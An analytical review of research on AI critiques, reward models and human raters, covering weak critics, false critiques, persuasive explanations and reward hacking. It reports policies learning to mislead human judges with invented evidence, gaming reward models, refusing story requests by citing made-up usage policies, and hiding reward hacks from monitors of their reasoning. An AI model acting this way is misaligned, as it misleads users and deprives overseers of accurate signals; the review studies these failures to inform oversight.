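A critic can be less capable than the policy. It may detect that an answer ignored a condition without being able to solve the problem. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having a 3.8-billion-parameter model criticise the answers of a 14-billion-parameter model, which then revised them.

One round of critique and revision raised the stronger model's accuracy from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA-Diamond. The comparison did not include revision without a critique, so much of the IFEval gain could come from simply having a second attempt. Bai and colleagues found that large models revised harmful replies about as well without a critique.

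Jin and colleagues also compared good and bad critiques on GPQA-Diamond. They took one critique from a chain where revision had fixed a wrong answer, or from one where it had spoiled a right answer, and reused it for other attempts at the same question. With four attempts per question, at least one was correct:

- 80.3% of the time with a critique that had fixed an answer
- 74.7% of the time with no critique
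- 72.2% of the time with a randomly chosen critique
- 68.2% of the time with a critique that had spoiled an answer

This measure misses some of the damage, because a spoiled answer does not affect the score if another attempt is correct. The best critiques also had an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose them by their results on the same question, and some may have revealed the answer. Still, the critiques that had spoiled one answer evidently made other attempts worse too.

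For training, Jin and colleagues keep a critique only if

*h* = (revised answer is correct) × (critique is relevant and useful)

equals 1, where each part is 1 if true and 0 if false. They then use essentially the same loss as SDPO, with fresh answers and critiques in each round of training.

The first check removes critiques that lead to wrong answers, but in the example of 1,000 answers it would pass about 95 false critiques whose revisions happened to stay correct. Training uses the critique to reassess the original answer, so the teacher could still mark down correct words in the original answer. Only the second check can catch these critiques. The first check also requires knowing which revisions are correct, which limits the method on the hard tasks where a weak supervisor would be most useful.

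Training raised the stronger model's average accuracy on IFEval from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%, and nearly all of that gain remained at the end. In a separate run, a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 121 science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%. Jin and colleagues report the peaks, which they selected using the same questions they used to measure improvement. Their evidence of improvement is therefore good for instruction following but weak for scientific reasoning.

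Filtering matters because small critics are often wrong or vague. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a study of small critics for coding agents, only 29% of the critiques from a fine-tuned critic were both correct and specific. The researchers sampled sets of ten critiques and had another model choose the best and worst in each. They trained the critic to prefer the best one, but used a pair only if that critique was correct and met some further conditions. The correctness check was needed because even the best of ten critiques can be wrong.

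### Random and consistent mistakes

The arithmetic so far treats the critic's mistakes as random. In that case, repeated revision can correct some of its own damage, because an answer broken in one round is a flawed answer in the next, and the critic has an 80% chance of catching it. With the rates from the example, the share of flawed answers after another round is

*p*′ = 0.6*p* + 0.045(1 − *p*).

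The share of flawed answers settles at 10.1%, which is also the break-even point. A policy that starts with 40% flawed answers would improve until about one in ten was flawed. The rates would change during real training, but a critic with random errors mainly limits how good the policy can become.

A consistent mistake is worse. Suppose the critic interprets "from 1 to n" as excluding n, and always objects to `range(1, n + 1)`. If each round breaks 30% of the functions that are still correct, 70% are correct after one round and 49% after two. The broken functions stay broken because the critic judges them correct. If such functions are rare, overall accuracy may barely change even though the policy gets nearly all of them wrong.

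Checking whether several critiques agree works well for catching random mistakes but poorly for consistent ones. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of self-distillation, describes GATES, a method that learns from what several sampled lines of reasoning agree on instead of assuming the teacher is correct. This should remove many occasional slips. But if the model misunderstands "from 1 to n", all the samples may agree on the wrong answer. Detecting that requires outside evidence, such as a test, a reference answer or a person who knows what the user meant.

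Few experiments have deliberately put false critiques into training data and measured the damage. The clearest is in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model to describe videos. Trained annotators wrote critiques of model-written captions, and a model used the critiques to improve the captions. The researchers then had Gemini 2.5 Pro alter the critiques. To make them inaccurate, it replaced a correct point with a false one, for example by changing the colour of a man's clothes, or invented a fault in a caption that was already right. Other versions left out a necessary correction, or pointed out a mistake without saying how to fix it.

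They trained the model on each version and tested it on three tasks. The caption and critique scores measure overlap with the wording of reference texts. The third is the share of pairs in which the model recognised the better caption, and guessing would give 50%.

| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Better caption recognised | Critique score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, with a second quality check | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
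| Human, without that check | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Mistakes noted without a fix | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Necessary corrections left out | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| False points added | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro from the video | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |

False critiques did the most harm of the three deliberate changes. A model trained on the improved captions without critiques scored 12.0 on captioning, so adding false critiques barely improved captioning. Leaving out corrections was nearly as harmful on that task, so a critic cannot solve the problem by saying less. Gemini's own critiques did little better than the deliberately spoiled ones.

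The experiment tested only one level of corruption, so it cannot show how much damage a false-positive rate of 15% would cause. Overlap with a reference caption is also a crude measure of accuracy. But the false points differed from video to video, so the model had no single misconception to learn. Evidently, mistakes without a common pattern can do serious damage when there are enough of them.

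## How critiques and long explanations mislead human overseers

In the captioning experiment, people wrote the critiques and a model learned from them. In assisted labelling, a model writes the critiques and a person uses them to judge an answer. The person's verdict becomes a training label even if the critique merely persuaded them and they didn't check the answer.

Raters who can't check everything rely on cues such as fluency, detail and length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) studied how far this misleads people. In a UC Irvine announcement (2025), Steyvers describes two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between what a model knows and what people think it knows, and people generally overestimate the model. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model can tell its right answers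 from its wrong ones and how well people can.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, reports that longer explanations made the 301 participants more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This added confidence can make a rater's labels less accurate even if she can still tell the answers apart as well as before. Suppose she approves any answer she is at least 60% sure of. With short explanations, she is 65% sure of a right answer and 55% sure of a wrong one, so she approves only the right one. If longer explanations add ten points to both, she approves both. Replacing the rater with a model would not necessarily help, because Kenton and colleagues' model judge also favoured length.

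Steyvers and colleagues also looked for ways to make explanations more informative. They found that cautious or confident wording changes how much people trust an answer, so they simulated a system that chooses its wording according to the model's own confidence *p*:

- low-confidence wording if *p* ≤ θ₁
- medium-confidence wording if θ₁ < *p* ≤ θ₂
- high-confidence wording if *p* > θ₂

The experiment simulated a system whose wording matches its confidence by discarding every response in which the two didn't match, so nobody in the experiment used such a system. Steyvers thinks changes of this kind can help users separate fact from fiction. Training on approval works against them, because cautious wording lowers people's confidence and so probably lowers the policy's reward. Moonshot's rule against hedging would penalise such wording directly.

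### Explanations raise agreement with wrong answers too

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of explanations on 308 people. Each person answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI assistant suggested an answer and was right half the time. Its answer appeared either alone or with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, or both. The researchers prepared all the responses in advance using commercial chatbots.

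| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Confidence when it was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.92 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.43 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.61 |

When answers came without explanations, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. Adding explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. If these verdicts were training labels, a policy would earn more reward by adding an explanation, whether or not its answer was correct.

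The explanations barely helped people spot the wrong answers. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.51 and for right answers at 5.52. Explanations also discouraged follow-up questions. When a wrong answer came alone, 65.3% of participants wanted to ask one, but only 27.6% did when it came with an explanation.

Explanations can still help ordinary users. According to the figures in the table, adding an explanation to a bare answer improves people's overall accuracy as long as the assistant is right more than about 30% of the time. But an overseer's job is to catch the wrong answers, and explanations made people worse at that.

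Sources were more useful, since they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the assistant was wrong, participants who opened a source got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but opened none. The participants who opened sources may simply have been more careful. The sources were also all real and mostly accurate, so the result is weak evidence about models that invent references.

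Participants also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7% of the time) than when it was consistent (83.3%). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues didn't control which explanations contained contradictions, so differences between the questions could account for some of the gap.

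### Does training on human approval teach models to mislead?

A policy trained for approval could learn to remove such contradictions without fixing the mistakes behind them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported almost exactly this.

The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests before deciding whether a program worked.

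People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had the passage and three minutes per question, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program. The false-positive rate here is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | People's error rate | False-positive rate |
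|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, people judged less accurately than chance. A new reward model trained on their verdicts would tend to learn the wrong preference.

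Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which readers noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One reader cited economic statistics it had made up as a reason to agree. The programs were also harder to read after training, so the students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One such program from the trained model passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easier to find.

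Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding answers that were actually correct. Those models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem.

The rewards for the question-answering task were more flawed than the original paper had revealed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code and found that the policy received fewer than 500 tokens of passages averaging about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 89% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received no passage text. Such a policy can do little except guess and then argue well for its answer, and the reward model can't penalise it for guessing wrong. When the researchers ran the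 original code themselves, the trained policies chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, which required switching the policy to Llama 3.1, a newer model that could read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed around 50%.

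In their summary, they attribute the original result entirely to the missing text. But when they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, although accuracy stayed close to chance. The new model or the new instructions must therefore explain part of the difference. Their definition of reward hacking was also narrow, since it would not have counted a policy that gained reward while its accuracy stayed at chance.

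Wen and colleagues defend the setup in a reply included in the forum version of the post. They say many developers shorten texts to save computation, and that a reward model without the passage imitates people who have no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues answer that the earlier experiments behind this design gave judges other help, such as a tool that verified quotations or an opponent who could object, and that this setup had neither.

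Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and their findings don't change its result that readers accepted more wrong answers after training. The experiment therefore remains good evidence that a policy may learn to persuade when its reward can't depend on the truth, and that arguments which fool a reward model can fool people too. It is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the policy and the reward model both have the information they need. A judge that scores a critique of a long report without reading the report lacks that information, much as Wen and colleagues' reward models did.

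The programming result has held up better. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the policy's tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But the result depends on the judgements of only ten students, and the rise in their error rates was barely significant (*p* = 0.049).

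Both sides accept the general danger. Chandna and colleagues say that optimising for approval from users, rather than from paid annotators, has already led production systems to mislead people.

### Verdicts, reasons and raw evidence

One obvious way to help hurried raters is to give them an AI assistant that has already checked the answer. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, with raters who judged whether individual sentences from Gemini's responses were factually accurate. The assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict.

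The assistant was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote of unassisted raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters were right on 71.3% and the assistant on 60.5%. The researchers therefore wanted people to judge those sentences, and tested nine ways of showing them the assistant's work, each with about 72 people. The table compares the main versions with unassisted raters.

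| What raters saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | Better (79.3%, against 71.3% unassisted) | No clear change (64.0%, against 61.5%) |
| Verdict alone | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Better (86%) | Worse |
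| All of these and confidence | Better (84%) | Worse |
| Two full arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters over-relied on the assistant when they saw its verdict together with its reasoning or confidence, accepting wrong advice where they would have done better alone. These displays helped most when the assistant was right, but a gain of 15 points on 60% of the sentences is cancelled by a loss of about 22 points on the other 40%. Overall, raters were not significantly more accurate with these displays than with no help.

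Search results with quotations were the only version that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% for individual unassisted raters to 73.3%. A program had checked that each quotation appeared on the web page, which rules out invented quotations but not selective ones. Wen and colleagues found that their models also picked misleading passages from the text. Jain and colleagues point out that the assistant's evidence may have been sound even when its verdict was wrong, which would explain why the evidence did no harm.

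An ordinary critique resembles the versions that caused over-reliance because it gives both a verdict and reasons. The critique "Don't include n," for example, gives the rater a conclusion about the number function. The equivalent of a quotation would be a test run showing only that the function returns 1, 2 and 3 when n is 3. The rater would then have to look at the user's request to decide whether the 3 belongs there.

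Two opposing arguments prevented over-reliance but gave no benefit when the assistant was right, so raters may have ignored them. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried a milder version, showing people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. The questions covered knowledge, reading, fact-checking and detecting deception. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%.

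Most of the gain came from questions the model had got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. It rose by 5.3 points on questions the model had got wrong, which could be due to chance. People tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The researchers call this over-reliance, but people did no worse on the questions the model got wrong than they had alone, so the experiment is stronger evidence of a failure to help than of harm. Unassisted accuracy was also so low that it had little room to fall.

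### One advocate or two

Raters in Jain and colleagues' study could search the web. Opposing arguments may help people more when they have less information. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using little-known scientific and technological subjects such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

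The debates raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a second format, one copy of the model argued for a single statement, and participants could question the model. The statement was true in half the cases. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but participants became more confident. Carro and colleagues use this format to represent ordinary RLHF, in which a rater hears only the policy's side.

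The improvement from debate is encouraging but less certain than it looks. The debate group happened to start well below 50% accuracy, which left it more room to improve. Its final accuracy was about nine points higher than the other group's, but with only 80 to 90 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

People who were more confident after reading a debate tended to be right more often. Of everyone who read a debate and then judged the question it addressed, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who were at least 75% confident. Weighting several people's votes by their confidence produced the best result for human judges, 65.3% accuracy. A group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

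Results for AI judges were mixed. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Accuracy for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The two larger models were still far more accurate than people after the debates, although the paper's title makes it sound as if people did better. These models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate and could more easily be misled by it.

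The researchers also gave some AI judges a false belief about the subject and had them deliberate in groups. When all the judges in a group of three were copies of the same model, those in the minority gave up a correct answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In groups of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. This is a reason not to treat agreement among copies of one judge as independent confirmation.

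None of the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment had been trained to win, so none was like the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained to persuade a judge.

### Showing critiques to raters

The best-supported change is to show raters evidence without a verdict. Jain and colleagues combined this with a rule that sends people only the sentences on which the assistant has low confidence and uses the assistant's verdicts for the rest. The assistant alone was 87.7% accurate. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when unassisted people judged the low-confidence sentences, and to 91.3% when the people judging them saw quotations. Some of the last gain may have come from practice, because many of the raters who saw quotations had done the task before.

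That rule works only if the model's confidence indicates which questions people would answer better. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues' wider set of tasks, combining unassisted people with the model raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify them. On the deception tasks, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

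Some evidence also supports asking raters to judge an answer before they see the critique. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on an AI's wrong advice when they had to make their own decision first. But deciding first isn't enough by itself. Carro and colleagues' participants all answered before hearing from the model, and the single advocate still left them more confident and no more accurate.

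Raters can also edit a critique, as the contractors working with CriticGPT did, instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. But people with less time or expertise might not do as well.

The kind of assistance that helps raters also changes as they gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated their study with the same pool of people, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference on the sentences where the assistant was unsure. The full display of reasoning, verdicts and confidence now cut the overall odds of a correct rating on those sentences by about a quarter. A developer who tested that display only on beginners would have judged it harmless on average, and would then have collected worse labels from the most experienced raters than they could have given unassisted.

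## Whether critiques are easier to game than scores

Written critiques played a part in most of the failures described so far, but that does not show that developers would do better without them, because policies also game plain scores. A fair comparison would use the same judge, task and amount of training in two runs, add written critiques to only one, and then measure the real quality of both policies' answers.

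The comparison would also have to specify how training uses the written feedback. An explanation written after the score and then discarded has no effect on gaming. A critique that the judge writes before scoring can change the score, a written penalty changes the reward itself, and revision and distillation use the critique to change the policy directly.

Text may make gaming worse for several reasons. A trained critic has its own reward, which can also go wrong, and Kenton and colleagues' critic learned to object to almost everything. Detailed feedback gives a policy more surface features to exploit, and a written criterion gives it a stated target. Text can also distract a judge from evidence it would otherwise use. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a British government test in which a model missed 19% of violations when it saw only another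 model's actions, and 51% when it also saw that model's reasoning.

On the other hand, a critique contains a claim that a reader can check. Reading the user's request and running one test is enough to tell whether "Don't include n" is right, whereas a score of 0.2 can only be compared with another score. A critique also shows where the fault is, and someone reading many critiques may notice a pattern of gaming that they would miss in a list of scores.

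These arguments are compatible, because the first set is about how many exploits exist and the second is about how quickly people can find and remove them. Critiques could create more exploits than scores and still lead to less gaming, but only if someone checks for those exploits.

### Plain scores under pressure

The classic study of gaming with plain scores is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and then optimised policies against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and fell. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score roughly followed

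*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

where *d* measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence between the two). α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the smaller model's errors catch up. Quality peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1), so a policy can train for longer before it declines if β is small relative to α. Text could improve a judge by raising α, by lowering β, or both. A test of the judge on fixed answers cannot show which, because the policy never moves.

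Scalar reward models, which output only a number, are still easy to exploit. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to get high scores from a reward model that ranked first on the RewardBench 2 test. They scrambled the trained model's output before scoring it, so the reward model received only gibberish. The gibberish averaged 43.8 points, compared with 17.5 for answers by GPT-5, and all 800 samples outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random strings averaged −3.4 and never outscored the GPT-5 answer, so the high scores came from optimisation and not from strangeness alone.

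An ordinary policy writes sentences, so it would be unlikely to produce these strings. The experiment shows that a reward model can give its highest scores to text that is nothing like a good answer, but it doesn't show that normal training leads to such text. It also isn't evidence that text is harder to game than scores, since Lyu and colleagues found that some language-model judges accepted meaningless answers too.

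More ordinary tricks also work on scalar reward models. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight of them on pairs that contained a good answer and a hacked one. The models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, and the largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of hack. When the hack was to remove hedges, a 3-billion-parameter model preferred the good answer only 21.4% of the time, so a policy trained on it would probably learn to omit hedges even if no one wrote a rule against them.

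Some of the benefits people hope to get from text may not require text. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trained a reward model on separate scores for several qualities as well as on overall preferences, which made the model harder to hack on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. A fair comparison therefore needs a third run, in which the judge gives more detailed feedback as numbers.

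### Judges that write before they score

Most direct comparisons test judges on fixed answers or use them to pick the best of several. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) survey this work in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. They find that generative reward models typically beat scalar ones built on the same model in some reasoning tasks, especially at picking answers. They also warn that a reward model's accuracy may not match its usefulness in training.

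One of the test sets used by Ye and colleagues, Chat Hard, includes bad answers with attractive surface features, which a policy that games its reward tends to produce. On this set, critiques from GPT-4 Turbo raised the accuracy of a reward model built on Command R from 73.9% to 82.5%, while critiques from a weak model lowered it to 71.7%. The GPT-4 Turbo critiques did lower the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions. Also, the Chat Hard answers were not written to fool the critic, and a policy in training would gradually learn to write some that were.

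Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest to the fair comparison in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of human judgement. The model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 judges on about 164,000 examples. They trained some judges to give only the score. They trained others to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well, then trained them further with a reward for accurate scores. They then trained policies on general instructions, with each judge supplying the reward.

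Judges that gave only scores and judges that reasoned first agreed with GPT-OSS-120B to a fairly similar degree on fixed answers, but they led to very different results in training. With a score-only judge, the policy's reward kept rising while GPT-OSS-120B's scores for its answers began to fall. Policies trained with reasoning judges reached very high scores from GPT-OSS-120B, and a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters did better than a score-only judge with 14 billion.

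The answers themselves suggest that text did not greatly reduce gaming, although it did by that measure. Policies trained with the reasoning judges had learned to refuse a request by citing a usage policy they had invented to fit it, and then to declare the refusal appropriate. GPT-OSS-120B gave such answers high marks, though a user who had asked for a story presumably would not. GPT-4.1 also rated them highly. It is the usual judge on the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where one of these policies, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing. Liu and colleagues had already added a rule against such tricks to the grading instructions, because policies in their preliminary runs had also written answers aimed at the judge.

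In terms of Wang, Hao and colleagues' formula, the reasoning judges had apparently learned GPT-OSS-120B's biases along with its standards for quality, so that model's scores could not reveal the exploit. The experiment is good evidence that a reasoning judge keeps matching the model it learned from for longer under optimization pressure, but poor evidence that policies game such a judge less.

The reasoning judges also had advantages other than text. They learned from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, which the score-only judges never saw, and they used far more computation for each verdict. Three further tests help to separate these factors:

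- Reasoning judges that practised on scores without first imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning were much less effective.
- Score-only judges that received rubrics from GPT-OSS-120B still failed to produce strong policies.
- Judges that reasoned at greater length produced better policies.

All three use GPT-OSS-120B's scores to measure success, so they share the problem above. Still, they suggest that the judges needed good reasoning to imitate and enough room to use it, and that writing something before the score or reading written criteria was not enough. A cleaner comparison would give the score-only judge the same amount of computation, perhaps by averaging the scores of several such judges, and would have people read the resulting answers.

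More detailed verdicts can also create new exploits. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes policies trained on a generative judge's verdicts on each step of a solution. When part of the reward was the share of correct steps, the policies split simple operations into many tiny steps. If four of a solution's five steps are correct, that share is 0.8. Splitting the four correct steps into sixteen raises it to 16/17, or about 0.94, without fixing the mistake. When the reward was instead divided by the number of steps, the policies put the whole solution into one step.

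Both exploits came from the formulas that turned the judge's verdicts into a reward, so a developer who used the same verdicts only to revise answers would have avoided them. A third exploit fooled the judge. The policies added an unrelated problem that they had already solved, and the judge graded that one instead. Rewards were perfect while accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. This happened only when the researchers had not restricted the answer format.

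### Dynalize: written penalties on top of a score

A developer can also keep a scalar reward model and add text only where the policy is exploiting it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, do this with a method called Dynalize:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, with their scores and a label showing which ones training would reinforce.
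2. It looks for a bad habit that the reward model seems to favour, and writes a penalty that describes it. The habit must appear in answers to at least two prompts, and each round adds one penalty at most.
3. A smaller model checks every new answer against the current penalties.
4. A penalty lapses once none of the sampled answers triggers it.

The reward is

reward model's score − λ × number of penalties triggered,

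with λ set to 0.5. These penalties are criteria more than critiques, because each one applies to all later answers. But they respond to what the policy has started doing, which a rubric fixed in advance cannot do.

Timing matters because the policy learns by comparing answers within a group, as in GRPO. If 60% of a group's answers have the habit, the penalty lowers their advantage by 0.2 and raises the others' by 0.3. If every answer has it, the penalty has no effect.

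Baldo and colleagues tested the method on replies to counselling patients and on short stories, using a 35-billion-parameter policy. They measured real quality with separate benchmarks.

| Task | Training reward | Best benchmark score | Average over steps 150–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling | With written penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
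| Stories | With written penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When training used only the reward model, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark score declined, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither habit is a fault in a single answer, so a critic that reads one answer at a time would probably miss both. A model that reads 32 answers together can find them.

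In the counselling test, GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark, so its biases could have inflated the improvement. But when Kimi K3 graded the replies instead, the late average was still 4.05 with penalties and 3.59 without. The evidence that written penalties reduced gaming here is fairly strong, although they also drew on the knowledge of a large extra model and required checking every answer.

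Baldo and colleagues also tried putting the same information into the reward model. They made about 15,000 new pairs of answers and retrained the reward model with them. In each pair, one answer scored high and triggered no penalties, while the other triggered at least one. The reward model's accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a new policy still gamed it, mostly in different ways.

This comes close to comparing text and scores with the same information. But the researchers retrained the reward model once, before training, while Dynalize kept adding penalties as new habits appeared. The advantage may come from updating during training, and text may just be an easy way to do that. Freezing the list of penalties at the start of a run would help show whether the updating or the text matters more.

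Dynalize can act only on habits that have already appeared, and a policy may satisfy the wording of a penalty while keeping a similar habit. A policy penalised for "Okay" could switch to "Alright", which would have to spread before a new penalty could target it.

### Penalising what a model writes about itself

Some of the habits in Baldo and colleagues' experiment also spread to the policy's reasoning, the text it writes before its answer. By the end of the run without penalties, the reasoning for 59% of stories named the online forum that the prompts came from, up from 1%, although the reward model did not score the reasoning. Overseers often read this reasoning for signs of gaming, and they may want to penalise those signs too.

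Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training acted directly on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model, including Gemini 4 Argon. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

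If the 26% reflects the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 were silent and 89 were open. By the end there were 126, 46 silent and 80 open. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled while open ones fell by only about a tenth, so the 61% drop in telltale words greatly exaggerates even the fall in open hacking. In a comparable run without access to the model's reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about level, which supports Google's conclusion that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the drop.

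Suppose a shortcut adds 0.4 to the reward and a penalty for mentioning it subtracts 0.5. Using the shortcut and mentioning it then lowers the reward by 0.1, while using it without mentioning it raises the reward by 0.4. Training can remove the penalty by removing either the shortcut or the mention, but only removing the mention keeps the 0.4.

Critiquing a policy's answer differs from critiquing its reasoning because the user receives the answer. If the policy deletes a faulty line of code after a critique, the code improves. But if it deletes "I'll just hard-code the expected outputs" from its reasoning, the code still contains the hard-coded outputs and the overseer has lost the best clue to them. Google therefore avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to a passage from the report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

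The line between the two is not always clear, because answers also contain remarks about how the policy produced them. A critique that objects to "I did not test this function" can teach the policy either to test its functions or to stop admitting that it hasn't tested them. Moonshot's rule against hedges has the same weakness. A critique is safer when its reward depends on the fault itself, such as whether the function passes a test, rather than on the policy's description of the fault.

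### What each signal offers

The last column of the table lists comparisons that would help separate the effect of text from the effects of extra information and computation.

| Signal | What it adds | What someone can check | Gaming that researchers have measured | Comparison still needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | How good one answer is, as a number | Whether another judge or a known answer agrees | Quality fell as reward rose (Baldo and colleagues); gibberish outscored GPT-5 (Zhang and colleagues) | One score, several scores and written reasons, with equal computation |
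| Preference | Which of two answers is better | Whether people choose the same answer | Policies gamed a judge sooner when it compared two answers (Kenton and colleagues) | The same pairs with and without critiques, through a full training run |
| Rubric | Which listed criteria an answer meets | The verdict on each criterion | A panel rejected up to 65% of newly earned credit in medicine (Mahmoud and colleagues) | A fixed rubric and answer-specific critiques from the same judge |
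| Critique | What is wrong with this answer, and where | Whether the fault exists and whether fixing it helps | Judges repeated points to match human critiques more often (Wang and colleagues) | Training on critiques and on the same critic's scores, with its false critiques left in |
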